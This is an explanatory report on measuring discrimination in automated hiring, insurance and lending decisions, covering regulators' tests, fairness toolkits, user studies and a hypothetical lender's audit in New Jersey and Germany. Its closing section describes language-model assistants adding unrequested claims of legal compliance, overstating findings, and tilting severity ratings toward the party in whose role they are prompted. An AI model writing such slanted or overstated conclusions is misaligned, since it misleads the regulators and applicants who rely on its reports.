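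Colorado had not adopted this draft when it extended its governance rule to car and health insurers in October 2025. New York State's Department of Financial Services took a looser approach in Circular Letter No. 7 of July 2024, which explains how it interprets existing insurance law. The letter lists statistics that insurers might use, including the impact ratio, the odds of refusal, standardised mean differences and significance tests. The department encourages insurers to use more than one but sets no threshold. Under the letter, an insurer that finds a disproportionate effect should ask whether it has a legitimate reason for the practice, and then whether a less discriminatory alternative would meet its needs. Insurers should confirm the current status of both documents with the regulators before designing a test around them.

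The choice of statistic can determine whether anyone investigates further. Suppose an insurer approves 900 of 1,000 white applicants and 840 of 1,000 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.93, well above the four-fifths threshold. But the odds of refusal are 1.7 times as high for Black applicants, and the approval gap is six percentage points, with a z-score of 4.0. If the gap remained after the permitted controls, Colorado's draft would require further tests. Under New York's letter, the insurer would have to choose which figure to act on and be ready to defend that choice.

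Colorado's short list of controls prevents an insurer from making a gap disappear by controlling for everything in its model. Some of the remaining gap may still have a good explanation, so the draft treats it as a reason for further testing. New York's approach can suit a wider range of products, but two insurers may report figures that aren't comparable.

### Are fixed formulas worth having?

There is a good case for prescribed tests. Because the rule specifies what an audit must contain, the Comptroller's staff could find problems that the city had missed. Gerchick and colleagues could combine 116 audits from 11 auditing firms and calculate what the missing data might hide. Neither would have been possible if every employer had chosen its own metric. A fixed formula is also easy to apply. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González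 Sendino (2025) describe software that their audit firm built to produce the required figures, although they also want better metrics and more reliable data.

The audits also made some companies look at their results for the first time. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that clients' reactions resembled the stages of grief, beginning with the claim that they must have sent the wrong data. Another had clients who thought their tools could not be biased because the companies had never recorded anyone's ethnicity. Several auditors wanted a mandatory standard metric, as long as it suited the purpose. Most of the auditors liked the aims of Local Law 144 but thought it a poor mechanism, and one described it as a flawed but necessary first attempt.

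Critics are right that the law's coverage is too narrow, but the formula is not the cause. UK pay gap reporting also uses fixed calculations, and it applies to every employer with at least 250 staff, so outsiders can usually tell who has failed to report. New York City could cover every employer above a certain size that uses software to score or rank applicants, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the results. Employers could then no longer avoid the law by describing the tool as a minor factor. The law would also cover some tools that hardly affect decisions, but their audits could be brief.

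A central register of audits would help too. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits, and some employers or auditors replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. The researchers recommend that employers send each audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them all and keep the old versions. Making every audit that easy to find would give employers even more reason to fear lawsuits. The city could instead require employers to file the full audit confidentially and publish a shorter summary, but applicants and researchers would lose much of the detail that made the errors visible.

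The criticism that a formula leaves out justification and alternatives is harder to answer. Under Local Law 144, an employer whose tool predicts job performance very well can publish the same ratio of 0.70 as an employer whose tool is useless. The first employer can reasonably complain that the public sees the disparity without the explanation. In its letter, New York State asks insurers for such an explanation, but a regulator can't check an explanation as easily as a division. The city could keep the fixed ratio and require employers whose ratio falls below a stated level to file their evidence that the tool is job related and the alternatives they tried. It would then need staff who can assess a validation study, and its department has so far had trouble checking the ratios.

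## How well do existing fairness toolkits serve legal and compliance users?

A fairness toolkit is software that computes fairness metrics and sometimes alters a model to improve them. Several free toolkits can produce the ratios in a New York City audit within seconds. Deciding which applicants to count and what the result means legally takes much longer, and toolkits help little with either.

### What goes in and what comes out

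Most toolkits start from a table with one row per person. Each row contains the person's group and the system's decision or score. To calculate error rates, the toolkit also needs the actual outcome for each person.

| Kind of tool | Examples | What else the user supplies | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code library | AI Fairness 360, Fairlearn | Python code | Metrics, and corrected data or models |
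| Audit report | Aequitas | A choice of metrics, reference groups and a tolerance | A report that marks each group as passing or failing |
| Interactive dashboard | What-If Tool, Responsible AI dashboard | Usually the model itself | Charts of results by group, and the effect of changing one person's details |
| Cloud service | Amazon SageMaker Clarify | A model and data in Amazon's cloud | Metrics before and after training, and alerts if a live model drifts |
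| Compliance product | SolasAI, Holistic AI | The model, and often company documents | Disparity tests and a search for alternative models (SolasAI), or bias audits and a register of AI systems (Holistic AI) |
| Government test kit | Singapore's AI Verify | The model, and answers about how the company manages it | A report that combines test results with those answers |

AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn are code libraries, so a compliance officer who can't program sees only the analyses a data scientist chooses to run. Both also include methods for reducing bias, some of which set a different cut-off for each group. A US employer that used such cut-offs in a hiring model would risk liability for disparate treatment, which the improved fairness score would not reflect.

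The compliance products match the legal steps more closely. SolasAI, for example, searches for less discriminatory alternatives. AI Verify covers a company's procedures as well as its model, but it sets no threshold for legal compliance. User studies have concentrated on free tools, so buyers have little independent evidence about commercial ones.

Free tools carry a different risk, because their makers may stop updating them. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025) examined 50 fairness projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found some much better maintained than others. A tool that nobody updates can stop working when the software it depends on changes. An auditor should check the date of the latest release before choosing a tool, and keep a copy of the version used in case a court wants the figures reproduced.

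### The Fairness Tree

Aequitas is the best-known attempt to reach users who don't program. A team at the University of Chicago released it in May 2018 for data scientists and policymakers, with a web page where users upload a spreadsheet. The team first tried it on real projects with both kinds of user, who complained that there were too many metrics and no guidance on which one suited their problem (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, *Aequitas*, 2018). The team then worked with policymakers to design the Fairness Tree, a flowchart that leads from a few policy questions to a metric.

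The user first chooses whether to focus on representation or errors. For representation, the user chooses between equal numbers from each group and numbers proportional to each group's size. For errors, the user states whether the decision helps or harms the people it selects, and whether it selects only a very small share of the population.

| Answers | What to compare between groups |
|---|---|
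| Representation, equal numbers | The number of people selected |
| Representation, in proportion | The selection rate |
| Errors, harmful decision, very small share | The share of selected people who were wrongly selected (false discovery rate) |
| Errors, harmful decision, larger share | The false positive rate |
| Errors, helpful decision, very small share | The share of people passed over who should have been selected (false omission rate) |
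| Errors, helpful decision, larger share | The false negative rate |

The tree works fairly well for a benefits agency that flags possible fraud. Investigations are harmful, so if the agency flags a substantial share of claims, the tree leads to the false positive rate, which is the right measure to compare for honest claimants.

It works less well for the warehouse hiring tool, which advanced 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women. A user who chooses proportional representation gets the impact ratio, which is 0.70. A user who chooses errors gets the false negative rates, because an interview helps the applicant and the tool selects a large share of applicants. Those rates are 25% for men and 50% for women. The tool fails on either measure at the common 80% tolerance. But a real employer could seldom calculate the false negative rates. And a US lawsuit would involve both branches, because the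 applicants would rely on selection rates and the employer would defend the tool's predictions.

Several questions that would decide the legal case do not appear in the tree at all.

| Missing question | Why it matters for the warehouse tool |
|---|---|
| Which law applies, and on what date? | The same gap may support a claim in one place or year and not in another |
| Which practice are the applicants challenging? | The experience requirement, not the scoring model, probably causes the gap |
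| Who belongs in the comparison pool? | Among experienced applicants, the impact ratio is 0.98 |
| Could chance explain the gap? | With 20 applicants of each sex instead of 100, it easily could |
| Did anyone use sex to decide? | Equal selection rates would not excuse it |
| Can the employer justify the practice? | The requirement excluded at least 10 capable women |
| Would another practice do? | A short training course might replace the requirement |

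The equal-numbers option is particularly awkward in law. *Users' Needs in Interactive Bias Auditing Tools* (Lenders and Calders, 2023) shows an Aequitas report on a model that predicts who has a high income. The model fails the equal-numbers test for race, partly because it predicts a high income for only 4 Asian or Pacific Islander people for every 100 white people who get that prediction. That group is small in the data, so the model could hardly pass without something like a quota. Title VII does not require employers to give preferential treatment to correct such an imbalance.

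The question about a very small share can also produce a misleading figure. In one of Saleiro and colleagues' examples, a US city wanted to offer help to the 150 people most likely to reoffend, out of about 400,000. The tree led the team to the false omission rate, which was 5.6% for Black people and 3.5% for white people, and they treated the ratio of 1.6 as bias in the model. But 150 places are too few to change these rates much. The published percentages imply that the pool included about 90,000 Black people, so even giving all 150 places to Black people who would otherwise have reoffended would have lowered their rate only to about 5.5%. The ratio therefore mostly reflects different reoffending rates in the two groups, and almost any model would fail the test. An employer that interviews 30 of 10,000 applicants would have the same problem.

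*FairCompass* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) builds on this idea by putting a larger decision tree next to charts of a model's results for different subgroups. When the user clicks on a metric in the tree, the program displays an explanation and plots the results. This probably makes the metrics easier to understand, but it also lets a company see how its model scores on each metric before choosing which to use.

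### What engineers said about toolkits

The first user studies asked engineers what they needed. *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits* (Lee and Singh, 2021) compared six free toolkits with the needs of practitioners in industry and found that the toolkits fitted poorly with other software, lacked good documentation and support, and could not handle some more complex cases. According to Lenders and Calders, the people they interviewed also wanted help finding proxies and a way to avoid spending time on gaps due to chance.

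In *Towards Fairness in Practice*, Richardson and colleagues (2021) had 20 machine-learning practitioners each use one of two toolkits, Aequitas or Google's Fairness Indicators, to make important decisions in a simulated scenario. Participants found broad patterns of discrimination easier to grasp when they could also see individual examples. Such examples might well help lawyers too, since their cases usually begin with one person's complaint.

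Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, observed practitioners thinking aloud as they worked with AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn. Eleven completed the sessions, and up to 56 people answered a follow-up survey. The researchers concluded that toolkits should do more to help practitioners put fairness problems in context and discuss and work on them with colleagues. That support matters when an engineer has to explain a disparity to the legal department, because a list of metrics does little to help.

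These studies are at least four years old, and developers may have fixed some of the faults. But research published in 2024 still found tools relying on other software that no longer worked with them, and many required considerable expertise in machine learning.

### Six tools that need no programming

Lenders and Calders, at the University of Antwerp, reviewed the earlier interviews and turned them into a checklist. They used it to score six interactive tools, including Aequitas, the What-If Tool and the Responsible AI dashboard. None of the six reported a confidence interval, the likely range of a disparity after allowing for chance. None let users define their own metrics or compare the training data with the test data. Only two could fully analyse combinations of characteristics, such as race and sex together.

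The missing confidence intervals are the most serious problem for legal users. One of the tools, DiscriLens, searches for groups in which men and women with similar characteristics get different results. In an example from the review, it highlights 11 people with long working hours and a high level of education. The model predicted a high income for four of the six men and none of the five women. Fisher's exact test gives a 6% probability of a gap at least that wide arising by chance. The evidence is even weaker because the program searched many groups to find this one. If an auditor put it in a report, the other side's expert could easily challenge it.

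DiscriLens also requires the user to choose which characteristics may explain a gap, and then shows only the remaining gaps. As in *Bilka*, the pensions case, that choice can remove most of a disparity. Lenders and Calders warn that an expert should consider these choices carefully, because a difference in jobs or hours may itself result from discrimination. A compliance officer who chooses these characteristics is therefore taking a position on a question that a court may later decide.

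The What-If Tool can change one detail of a person's record and recalculate the score. In the Antwerp example, changing a woman's recorded sex to male raised her predicted chance of a favourable result from 0.28 to 0.54. This resembles a paired-profile test and could be useful evidence of direct discrimination. But if the record also lists her as a wife, the new profile describes a man listed as a wife, and the model was probably trained on few such records. Like some of the code libraries, the tool also lets users set a separate cut-off for each group.

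Even specialists can confuse the metrics. Lenders and Calders define the true positive rate as the probability that someone the model approves deserves approval. That is precision; the true positive rate is the probability that someone who deserves approval gets it. For the warehouse tool, precision is 90% for men and 86% for women, but the true positive rate is 75% for men and 50% for women. An auditor who used the wrong definition would report a gap of four points instead of 25. A tool that shows the numbers behind each percentage would make this mistake easier to catch.

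### What auditors use

In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) studied everything an auditor might use, not just fairness toolkits. They collected 390 tools between August 2022 and September 2023, counting documents such as checklists as well as software. They also held 27 interviews with 35 people who carry out audits or build audit tools, about ten of whom worked for government agencies.

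About half the tools helped auditors set or manage standards, and nearly a third measured performance. Only two helped them communicate the results, and both just displayed datasets. The researchers found no tool made for cleaning and organising audit data, although one government auditor estimated that 90% of the work was making sense of the tables and finding meaningful metrics. An investigator who receives a company's records in an unfamiliar format has the same problem, which more metrics won't solve.

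Several interviewees had trouble connecting legal rules with measurements. One described a "culture or communications gap" between legal and compliance staff and engineers. An auditor at a civil society group said it was unclear which metrics to use, even with a legal standard in mind. A participant at a large technology company suggested that regulators write guidance in three parts: a legal minimum in non-technical language, more precise and feasible ways to meet it, and best practices for companies that want to do more. The same structure would suit software for compliance officers, provided it kept the legal minimum separate from the recommendations.

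Auditors often adapted tools or built their own. In a separate survey of 152 auditors, cited by Ojewale and colleagues, 62% used existing tools such as AI Fairness 360, but only 7% used a standardised framework for the whole audit. Two auditors can therefore run the same library on the same hiring data and reach different conclusions because they made different choices beforehand.

### Newer reviews and assistants

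The number of tools has grown, but it is still unclear who should use them. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) classified 226 tools by the people they serve and the stage of development they address. The creators of only 82 (36%) gave any evidence that they had checked whether the tool was usable or effective. Of those 82, 78% addressed the work of developers, 18% that of organisational leaders and 10% that of communities affected by AI. Fewer than a quarter covered deployment.

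The review provides little information about legal users. It groups compliance experts with product managers and interface designers, and auditors with the people who install systems. It also excluded tools meant for governments or policymakers, so it doesn't cover regulators' tools. The 36% figure is generous because the review counted a hypothetical case study or a test of the code as a check, and neither shows that a compliance officer could use the tool to make a sound decision.

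Automated machine learning (AutoML) software chooses and tunes a model for the user, so some employers no longer need a data scientist to build a hiring model. In *Designing for Ethical AI*, Narayanan (2025) evaluated eight AutoML tools for hiring, four with a graphical interface and four that require code. Narayanan worked through typical tasks, such as finding bias and producing an audit report, as a non-expert might, and tested the resulting models on personnel data.

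Users of most of the tools had to find bias themselves. Few tools displayed warnings, many kept no clear record of changes that affected fairness, and very few had charts comparing fairness metrics across groups. These findings don't apply equally to all eight tools. According to the thesis, DataRobot and Dataiku have added features such as bias detection and audit trails.

The missing records would hurt an employer in a lawsuit, because it may have to show why it chose one model over another. The thesis also criticises the tools for giving users too little control over fairness settings, but a legal user might want less control, because a personnel manager who can raise women's scores with a slider can break the law by doing so.

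Narayanan describes demographic parity difference as one of the legal fairness metrics, but the usual US calculation is the impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by the other's. If an employer selects 5% of men and 3% of women, the difference is two percentage points, while the impact ratio is 0.60. A manager who saw only the difference in an AutoML tool could find the result reassuring even though the ratio is well below the four-fifths threshold.

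A conversational assistant might be easier to use than a dashboard. *Bita* (Johnson, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos, 2025) describes an assistant that helps software testers look for possible bias, review their test plans and decide what to explore next. It retrieves passages from research on fairness testing and gives them to a language model from OpenAI or Google, which writes the reply. Because the advice is linked to its sources, testers can check it.

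The researchers tried Bita with fixed prompts on two products, a sign language translator and a "smart lipstick" device. It sensibly suggested testing the translator with older signers and the lipstick on different skin tones, among other things. But neither product decides who gets a job or a loan, and the documents Bita searches are about testing, not discrimination law. In a published screenshot, a conversation about a loan approval system turns into advice on scheduling appointments. The user's test plan may have concerned appointments, but a compliance officer would need to see which document the advice was based on.

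Johnson and colleagues also compare Bita with 42 other tools and conclude that only Bita meets all their criteria. The comparison is unreliable because they credit 39 of the other tools with bias detection in the text but only 22 in the table. The table also lists AI Fairness 360 as lacking bias detection, although detecting bias is one of its main functions.

### Who took part in the studies?

| Study | Participants | What they did |
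|---|---|---|
| Lee and Singh | Machine-learning practitioners | Discussed their needs and the gaps in free toolkits |
| Richardson and colleagues | 20 machine-learning practitioners | Made decisions with a toolkit in a simulated scenario |
| Deng and colleagues | 11 practitioners in full sessions, up to 56 in a survey | Used two code libraries while thinking aloud |
| Lenders and Calders | None | The researchers scored six tools |
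| Ojewale and colleagues | 35 auditors and tool builders, about ten of them in government | Described their work in interviews |
| Narayanan | None | The researcher simulated non-expert users |
| Johnson and colleagues | None | The researchers entered fixed prompts |

None of these studies gave regulators, lawyers or compliance officers a toolkit and checked whether they reached a sound legal conclusion. Ojewale and colleagues interviewed government staff about their work but did not test them on a task. Saleiro and colleagues asked policymakers to use Aequitas before its release, but they don't report how many took part or how well they did. Lenders and Calders mention one project that held workshops with loan officers as well as data scientists, but loan officers don't usually judge whether lending decisions are lawful.

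The evidence about missing features is fairly strong, because anyone can check whether a tool reports, for example, a confidence interval. There is much less evidence about how legal users would act on the results. None of these studies measured how often lawyers take "failed" to mean "unlawful", or whether the Fairness Tree helps regulators choose a better metric than consulting a statistician would.

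Engineers' preferences may also be a poor guide to what legal users need. The engineers and auditors in the earlier interviews wanted metrics they could adapt to their own product, but a regulator comparing 20 employers would probably prefer a metric that the employers can't change.

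## What should a tool for legal users do, and should it give a verdict?

A tool for regulators, auditors and compliance officers should guide them through the steps of a discrimination inquiry in order. It should do the calculations, ask a named person to make each judgement, and record both.

| Step | What software computes | What a named person decides | What the software stores |
|---|---|---|---|
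| Applicable rule | Which rules in its library match the place, product and date | Which rules apply, and who must prove what | The rule's text and version, and the lawyer's reasons |
| Decision and group definitions | Counts for each group, including people whose group is unknown | Which decision is at issue, which groups to compare, and whether the company may use the data | Definitions, data sources, and the legal basis for using sensitive data |
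| Comparison pool | Results for every plausible pool | Which pool fits the practice under challenge | Each filter, and how many people it removed |
| Disparity and uncertainty | Rates, gaps, ratios and likely ranges, with and without controls | Which test and controls to use, and whether the gap matters | The code, a copy of the data, and every run, including discarded ones |
| Justification | How well scores predict the real outcome in each group | What the aim is, and whether the evidence shows the practice is necessary | The aim, the validation study, and who assigned the labels |
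| Alternatives | The disparity and performance of other models on held-out data | How much loss to tolerate, and whether to switch | Every candidate, and the reason for rejecting it |
| Sign-off | Missing entries, and changes since the last approval | Whether to launch, change or stop; a lawyer writes any legal conclusion | Names, dates, objections, and whether the model is a draft, approved or live |
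| Monitoring | New gaps, staff overrides and changes in the rules | Which changes reopen which step | Alerts, complaints, responses and deletion dates |

The software should ask for the first three rows, the statistical test and the tolerated loss before it displays any results, so that nobody can choose them to suit the outcome. A user may have a good reason to change an entry later, so the software should allow this but keep the old entry and ask for the reason.

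The tool should also store the text of each rule, because a rule can remain in force in one jurisdiction after an agency withdraws it in another. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) incorporate the federal Uniform Guidelines of 1978 and apply them to every characteristic that state law protects. If the EEOC withdraws the guidelines, New Jersey's version will probably remain. A tool that deleted the guidelines' four-fifths rule everywhere would then be wrong for employers there.

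Much of the work is record-keeping. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) breaks the Act's high-risk duties into 11 requirements and 66 checks. It labels 53 of the checks as controls, meaning procedures or documents, and only 13 as tests of the system itself. One test is to verify that the provider applied fairness metrics across protected groups, but the breakdown names no metric or threshold, so a person still has to choose them.

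The row on disparity lists the size of a gap separately from its uncertainty. *Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) describes a decision-tree tool for the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires the largest online platforms to assess risks to fundamental rights. The tool similarly records how severe a problem is separately from how strong the evidence for it is. A single red, amber or green score would hide that difference. Users also enter a rating and a written reason at each stage of a proportionality test, which would suit the row on justification.

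People affected by a system can help to define the groups. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, asked 18 people with no AI training to write their own fairness criteria for a credit-rating model, and they produced 47. Fifteen of the criteria applied a standard metric, and only two of those fifteen concerned age or sex. Some participants wanted to protect people with more than two dependants, and one wanted unskilled workers with good credit to have the same chance of a good rating as everyone else. Neither criterion is a legal test, but a model that penalises people with several dependants may harm one sex or ethnic group more than another. The software could therefore keep a list of groups that applicants suggest, and a lawyer could decide which of them relate to a protected characteristic.

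### One credit model in New Jersey and Germany

A hypothetical online lender uses the same scoring model for home loans in New Jersey and Germany. In January 2027 it plans an update that adds each applicant's weekly working hours, obtained from a payroll data company. Its analysts run last year's applications through the current model, the update, and a version of the update without working hours.

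| Applicants and model | Men approved | Women approved | Gap in points (95% range) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, present model | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 464 of 800 (58%) | 2 (−3 to 7) | 0.97 |
| New Jersey, update | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 416 of 800 (52%) | 8 (3 to 13) | 0.87 |
| New Jersey, update without hours | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 456 of 800 (57%) | 3 (−2 to 8) | 0.95 |
| Germany, present model | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | 360 of 600 (60%) | 2 (−3 to 7) | 0.97 |
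| Germany, update | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | 318 of 600 (53%) | 9 (4 to 14) | 0.85 |
| Germany, update without hours | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | 354 of 600 (59%) | 3 (−2 to 8) | 0.95 |

The analysts estimate that 4.2% of approved borrowers would default under the current model, 3.9% under the update, and 4.0% under the version without working hours. The two inquiries can share the code, the rescoring, the comparison by sex and the search for alternatives. They need separate comparison pools, because a gap among German applicants is not evidence of a gap among New Jersey applicants.

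The inquiries first differ in which groups to compare. In New Jersey, the lender has recorded its home loan applicants' race, so it can repeat the table by race. Mayer Brown's *Attention Lenders* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that New Jersey protects more characteristics than federal lending law does. The state's list includes civil union status and liability for military service, which a menu built for federal law would omit. In Germany, the lender knows applicants' sex and age but not their ethnicity. Before the lender asks for ethnicity, its data protection officer must decide whether the strict conditions of Article 4a allow it. German law also covers age discrimination in some everyday contracts, and a German lawyer must decide whether these loans are among them.

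When the analysts compare only applicants who work similar hours, the gap between men and women nearly vanishes. But the use of working hours is the practice under challenge, as it was in *Bilka*, the pensions case, so the lender should report the gap with and without adjusting for hours in both countries. The German lawyer should also consider whether working hours are a direct proxy for sex, though they probably aren't, because many men work part-time too.

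The two inquiries are more alike on alternatives than US and EU law usually are. In New Jersey employment cases, the complainant has to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. But for housing and "housing financial assistance", which appears to include home loans, the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights puts the burden on the respondent, so the lender must show that no such alternative would achieve its aim. It can do so by identifying the options it considered and explaining how and why it chose among them. A German court would also expect the lender to address alternatives when it argues that the update is necessary. The same log of candidates can therefore support both defences, but here it undermines both, because dropping working hours would restore most of the lost approvals for women and add only about one default per 1,000 loans.

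In New Jersey, the rule allows a challenge to a policy once a company has approved or announced it, even before launch, but not while the company is still debating it. The software should therefore record the date a draft model is approved. In Germany, the lender needs the release history to show whether a later redesign brings the model under the AI Act's high-risk duties.

The lender adopts the version without working hours. In New Jersey it must also take reasonable steps to ensure that any outside data or software it still relies on is consistent with the state's discrimination law.

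| | New Jersey report | German report |
|---|---|---|
| The lender can write | Among last year's applicants, the model would approve 60% of men and 57% of women, with a likely gap of −2 to 8 points. | The figures for German applicants are 62% and 59%, with the same likely range. |
| | We compared three versions and rejected the one that used working hours, for these reasons. | We did not test for ethnic disparities, because we held no data on ethnicity. |
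| | Our lawyer's opinion, signed and dated, is in a separate file. | Our German lawyer's opinion, signed and dated, is in a separate file. |
| The lender should not write | The model complies with the Law Against Discrimination. | The model does not discriminate by ethnicity. |
| | No less discriminatory alternative exists. | The model is lawful because its impact ratio is above 0.8. |
| | Women and men have equal chances. | The model meets the AI Act's high-risk requirements. |

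The claim about alternatives is too broad because the lender tried only three versions. The lender could still argue in court that it had met its burden, but a lawyer should make that argument.

### How researchers evaluated similar designs

*A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (Hollanek, Vignali and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit for the AI Act that academics in Britain and an AI company in Italy built together. This free web application, mainly for product managers, comes closest to a finished product for companies. For each task, it explains what to do, why, and where the duty appears in the Act, and it separates legal requirements from optional advice. Users type their answers into a workbook and download them as a record for an audit.

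| Design | Who took part | What the researchers examined | What they left untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buscemi and colleagues' mapping | One project at the vehicle maker Scania | Whether the mapping could organise checks on software that detects cyberattacks | How users fare with it, and any system that makes decisions about people |
| Hollanek and colleagues' toolkit | An advisory board of 12, later 23; 74 people in three sessions | Content, navigation and fit with existing work | Use on a real system |
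| Sekwenz and colleagues' decision tree | Workshops with 4, 11 and 20 participants, and simulated users | Structure and clarity, using two scenarios | Use in a real audit |
| Luo and colleagues' prototype | 18 members of the public | Whether they could turn their ideas into measurable criteria | Other fields, and legal users |

The evidence on legal users is thin. In the Scania project, the check for bias in data became a check that the training data included a balanced set of cyberattacks, which does not test for discrimination. A telecommunications company's lawyers and data protection officers took part in one of the sessions with the AI Act toolkit, but they reviewed the tool rather than using it to decide a case. The largest workshop on the decision tree had one participant from a regulator, and the smallest included co-authors of the paper.

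The study with members of the public is more encouraging. Participants reported a fairly low workload, 7 on a scale up to 21, and averaged 89 out of 100 on a quiz about fairness concepts. However, each session took about 95 minutes, and researchers sat with the participants and wrote code whenever the prototype couldn't handle an idea. A company would need staff who could provide the same help.

### Should the software give a verdict?

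If the software reports a dozen figures but no threshold, the compliance officer has to invent one. A large bank can pay lawyers to interpret the figures every time, but a small lender may decide not to test at all. A common pass mark would also let regulators compare companies, as New York City's prescribed ratios partly do. Companies without an official threshold tend to set private ones, which outsiders can't examine.

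The lender's update is a good argument against a pass mark. Software that approved any ratio above 0.8 would have approved the update in both countries, even though it cut women's approval rate by six or seven points and a nearly equal model did not. A pass mark of 0.9 would have stopped the update, but it would also stop models whose disparities a lender can justify. New Jersey's rule requires "a case-specific, fact-based inquiry" into justification and alternatives, which a ratio cannot replace.

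People may also mistake a pass for legal clearance. Several people who tried Hollanek and colleagues' toolkit, which gives no pass mark, asked whether completing every task would make them fully compliant. The designers added a page on what users can expect, and they show progress with colours instead of check marks. Colours may not help much, since people are used to green meaning "go". These few questions show that software can encourage this mistake without displaying a pass, but they don't show how often lawyers or managers would make it.

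Software can safely give a verdict on a narrow question with a fixed answer, such as whether an auditor applied New York City's formula correctly or whether a required entry is missing. It should not give a verdict on whether a practice is lawful. This limit leaves the compliance officer's problem unsolved, but two compromises address it.

One is a flag that triggers a review. The lender could adopt a policy with three results:

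- "review needed", if the whole 95% range lies above zero, or if another model within the tolerated loss would cut the gap by at least two points;
- "inconclusive", if the range includes both zero and a gap of five points or more;
- "no review triggered", in all other cases.

The update needs a review in both countries. The result for the version without working hours is inconclusive because its range runs up to eight points, so the lender should retest that version after receiving more applications. The comparison between the two versions is more certain because both scored the same people. A regulator could publish default flags for small firms, which would keep much of the low cost and comparability of a pass mark.

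A flag can turn into a pass mark if reviewers approve every flagged model, or if developers learn to keep their models just below the threshold for a flag. The software should record the result of every review and send some unflagged models to a reviewer at random. A large platform would also need to set a minimum gap so that the policy doesn't flag trivial ones.

The other compromise is a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from some liability if they test and document their systems. Colorado's AI Act, before its 2026 rewrite, would have presumed that a deployer had used reasonable care if it followed the Act's procedures. The New Jersey Legislature's *NJ S4279* (2026), a bill on automated housing and credit decisions, would not protect a lender for testing alone. The lender could defend itself only by showing that it had a substantial, legitimate purpose and that no less discriminatory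 alternative was available.

A safe harbour would give small firms more certainty and make companies less afraid of what a test might find. But it could reward paperwork, because a company could complete most of the 66 checks in Buscemi and colleagues' mapping without measuring the system's effect on anyone. A reasonable version would protect a company from penalties only if it had acted on what it found, and would not protect it from claims by the people it harmed.

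### Legal privilege and disclosure

The lender's lawyers may want to run the whole test under legal privilege, which keeps confidential legal advice out of an opponent's hands. This lets staff write frankly that a gap looks bad. But if the lender defends its model by describing the alternatives it considered, as New Jersey's rule encourages, a US court will probably make it disclose the records of that search. US privilege also doesn't generally cover facts, such as approval counts, merely because a lawyer asked for them. Regulation B protects some voluntary self-tests that create new information, such as paired-profile tests, but not analyses of existing loan files.

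The software should keep two files from the start. One would hold the definitions, data, code, results and business reasons, which the lender should expect to show to a regulator. The other would hold legal advice, open only to the lawyers and the people they advise. A comment box beside each result is risky, because a manager may type "this is probably illegal" into the factual file. German rules on privilege differ, so the lender's German lawyer should decide how to handle legal advice in Germany.

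New laws may reduce what companies can keep private. The New Jersey bill would require an impact assessment at least every two years and let state officials inspect the records, but companies would not have to disclose source code or trade secrets.

### Who controls the auditor's test?

An auditor who only reruns the lender's settings in the lender's software confirms only the arithmetic. An EU regulation on audits under the Digital Services Act, which Sekwenz and colleagues quote, requires auditors to choose their samples "without interference by the audited provider". Fairness software could apply the same principle by giving the auditor a separate workspace. The auditor would see every application, including those the lender's filters removed, and choose the comparison pool before seeing the lender's results.

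The business model behind a tool can also affect independence. A global consultancy bought the Italian company that helped build the AI Act toolkit, and it lets its clients run customised copies on their own systems. Income from these copies helps keep the public version free. Clients can remove tasks from their copies and fill in standard answers in advance, which saves time but could hide an awkward question. An auditor should be able to see what a client removed, and a firm that set up a client's copy should not audit the results.

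### Assistants that draft legal conclusions

A language model can turn the lender's figures into a readable report in seconds, and it may add an unrequested legal conclusion. Given the version without working hours, it might write that the lender found no significant disparity and therefore complies with the law. Reporting no significant disparity is misleading because the range includes a gap of eight points, and legal compliance doesn't follow from that finding.

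The role in the prompt may also affect the conclusion. Sekwenz and colleagues had Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 complete their decision tree in several roles, for a scenario about AI-generated sexual images of people who had not consented. The model rated the severity of the interference with non-discrimination as 2 when it played the platform's compliance team, 3 as the European Commission, 4 as an academic and 5 as a campaign group. As the compliance team, it also rated the financial loss much higher than as an auditor, possibly because it counted the platform's own losses instead of the users'. The researchers treat these results as a design exercise, not as evidence about real institutions. The results still give buyers reason to be cautious about an assistant whose vendor has instructed it to act as "a helpful compliance officer".

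A more capable model might still write one-sided drafts, since good lawyers also argue for whoever hired them. But readers know whom a lawyer represents, so the software should display the assistant's instructions and store them with the draft. It could also have the assistant draft the applicant's case and then the lender's from the same file, so that the lawyer sees the weak points of both. The assistant is useful for finding the relevant passage of a rule, listing missing entries and describing stored figures, with each sentence linked to its source, but the lawyer who signs the legal conclusion should write it.
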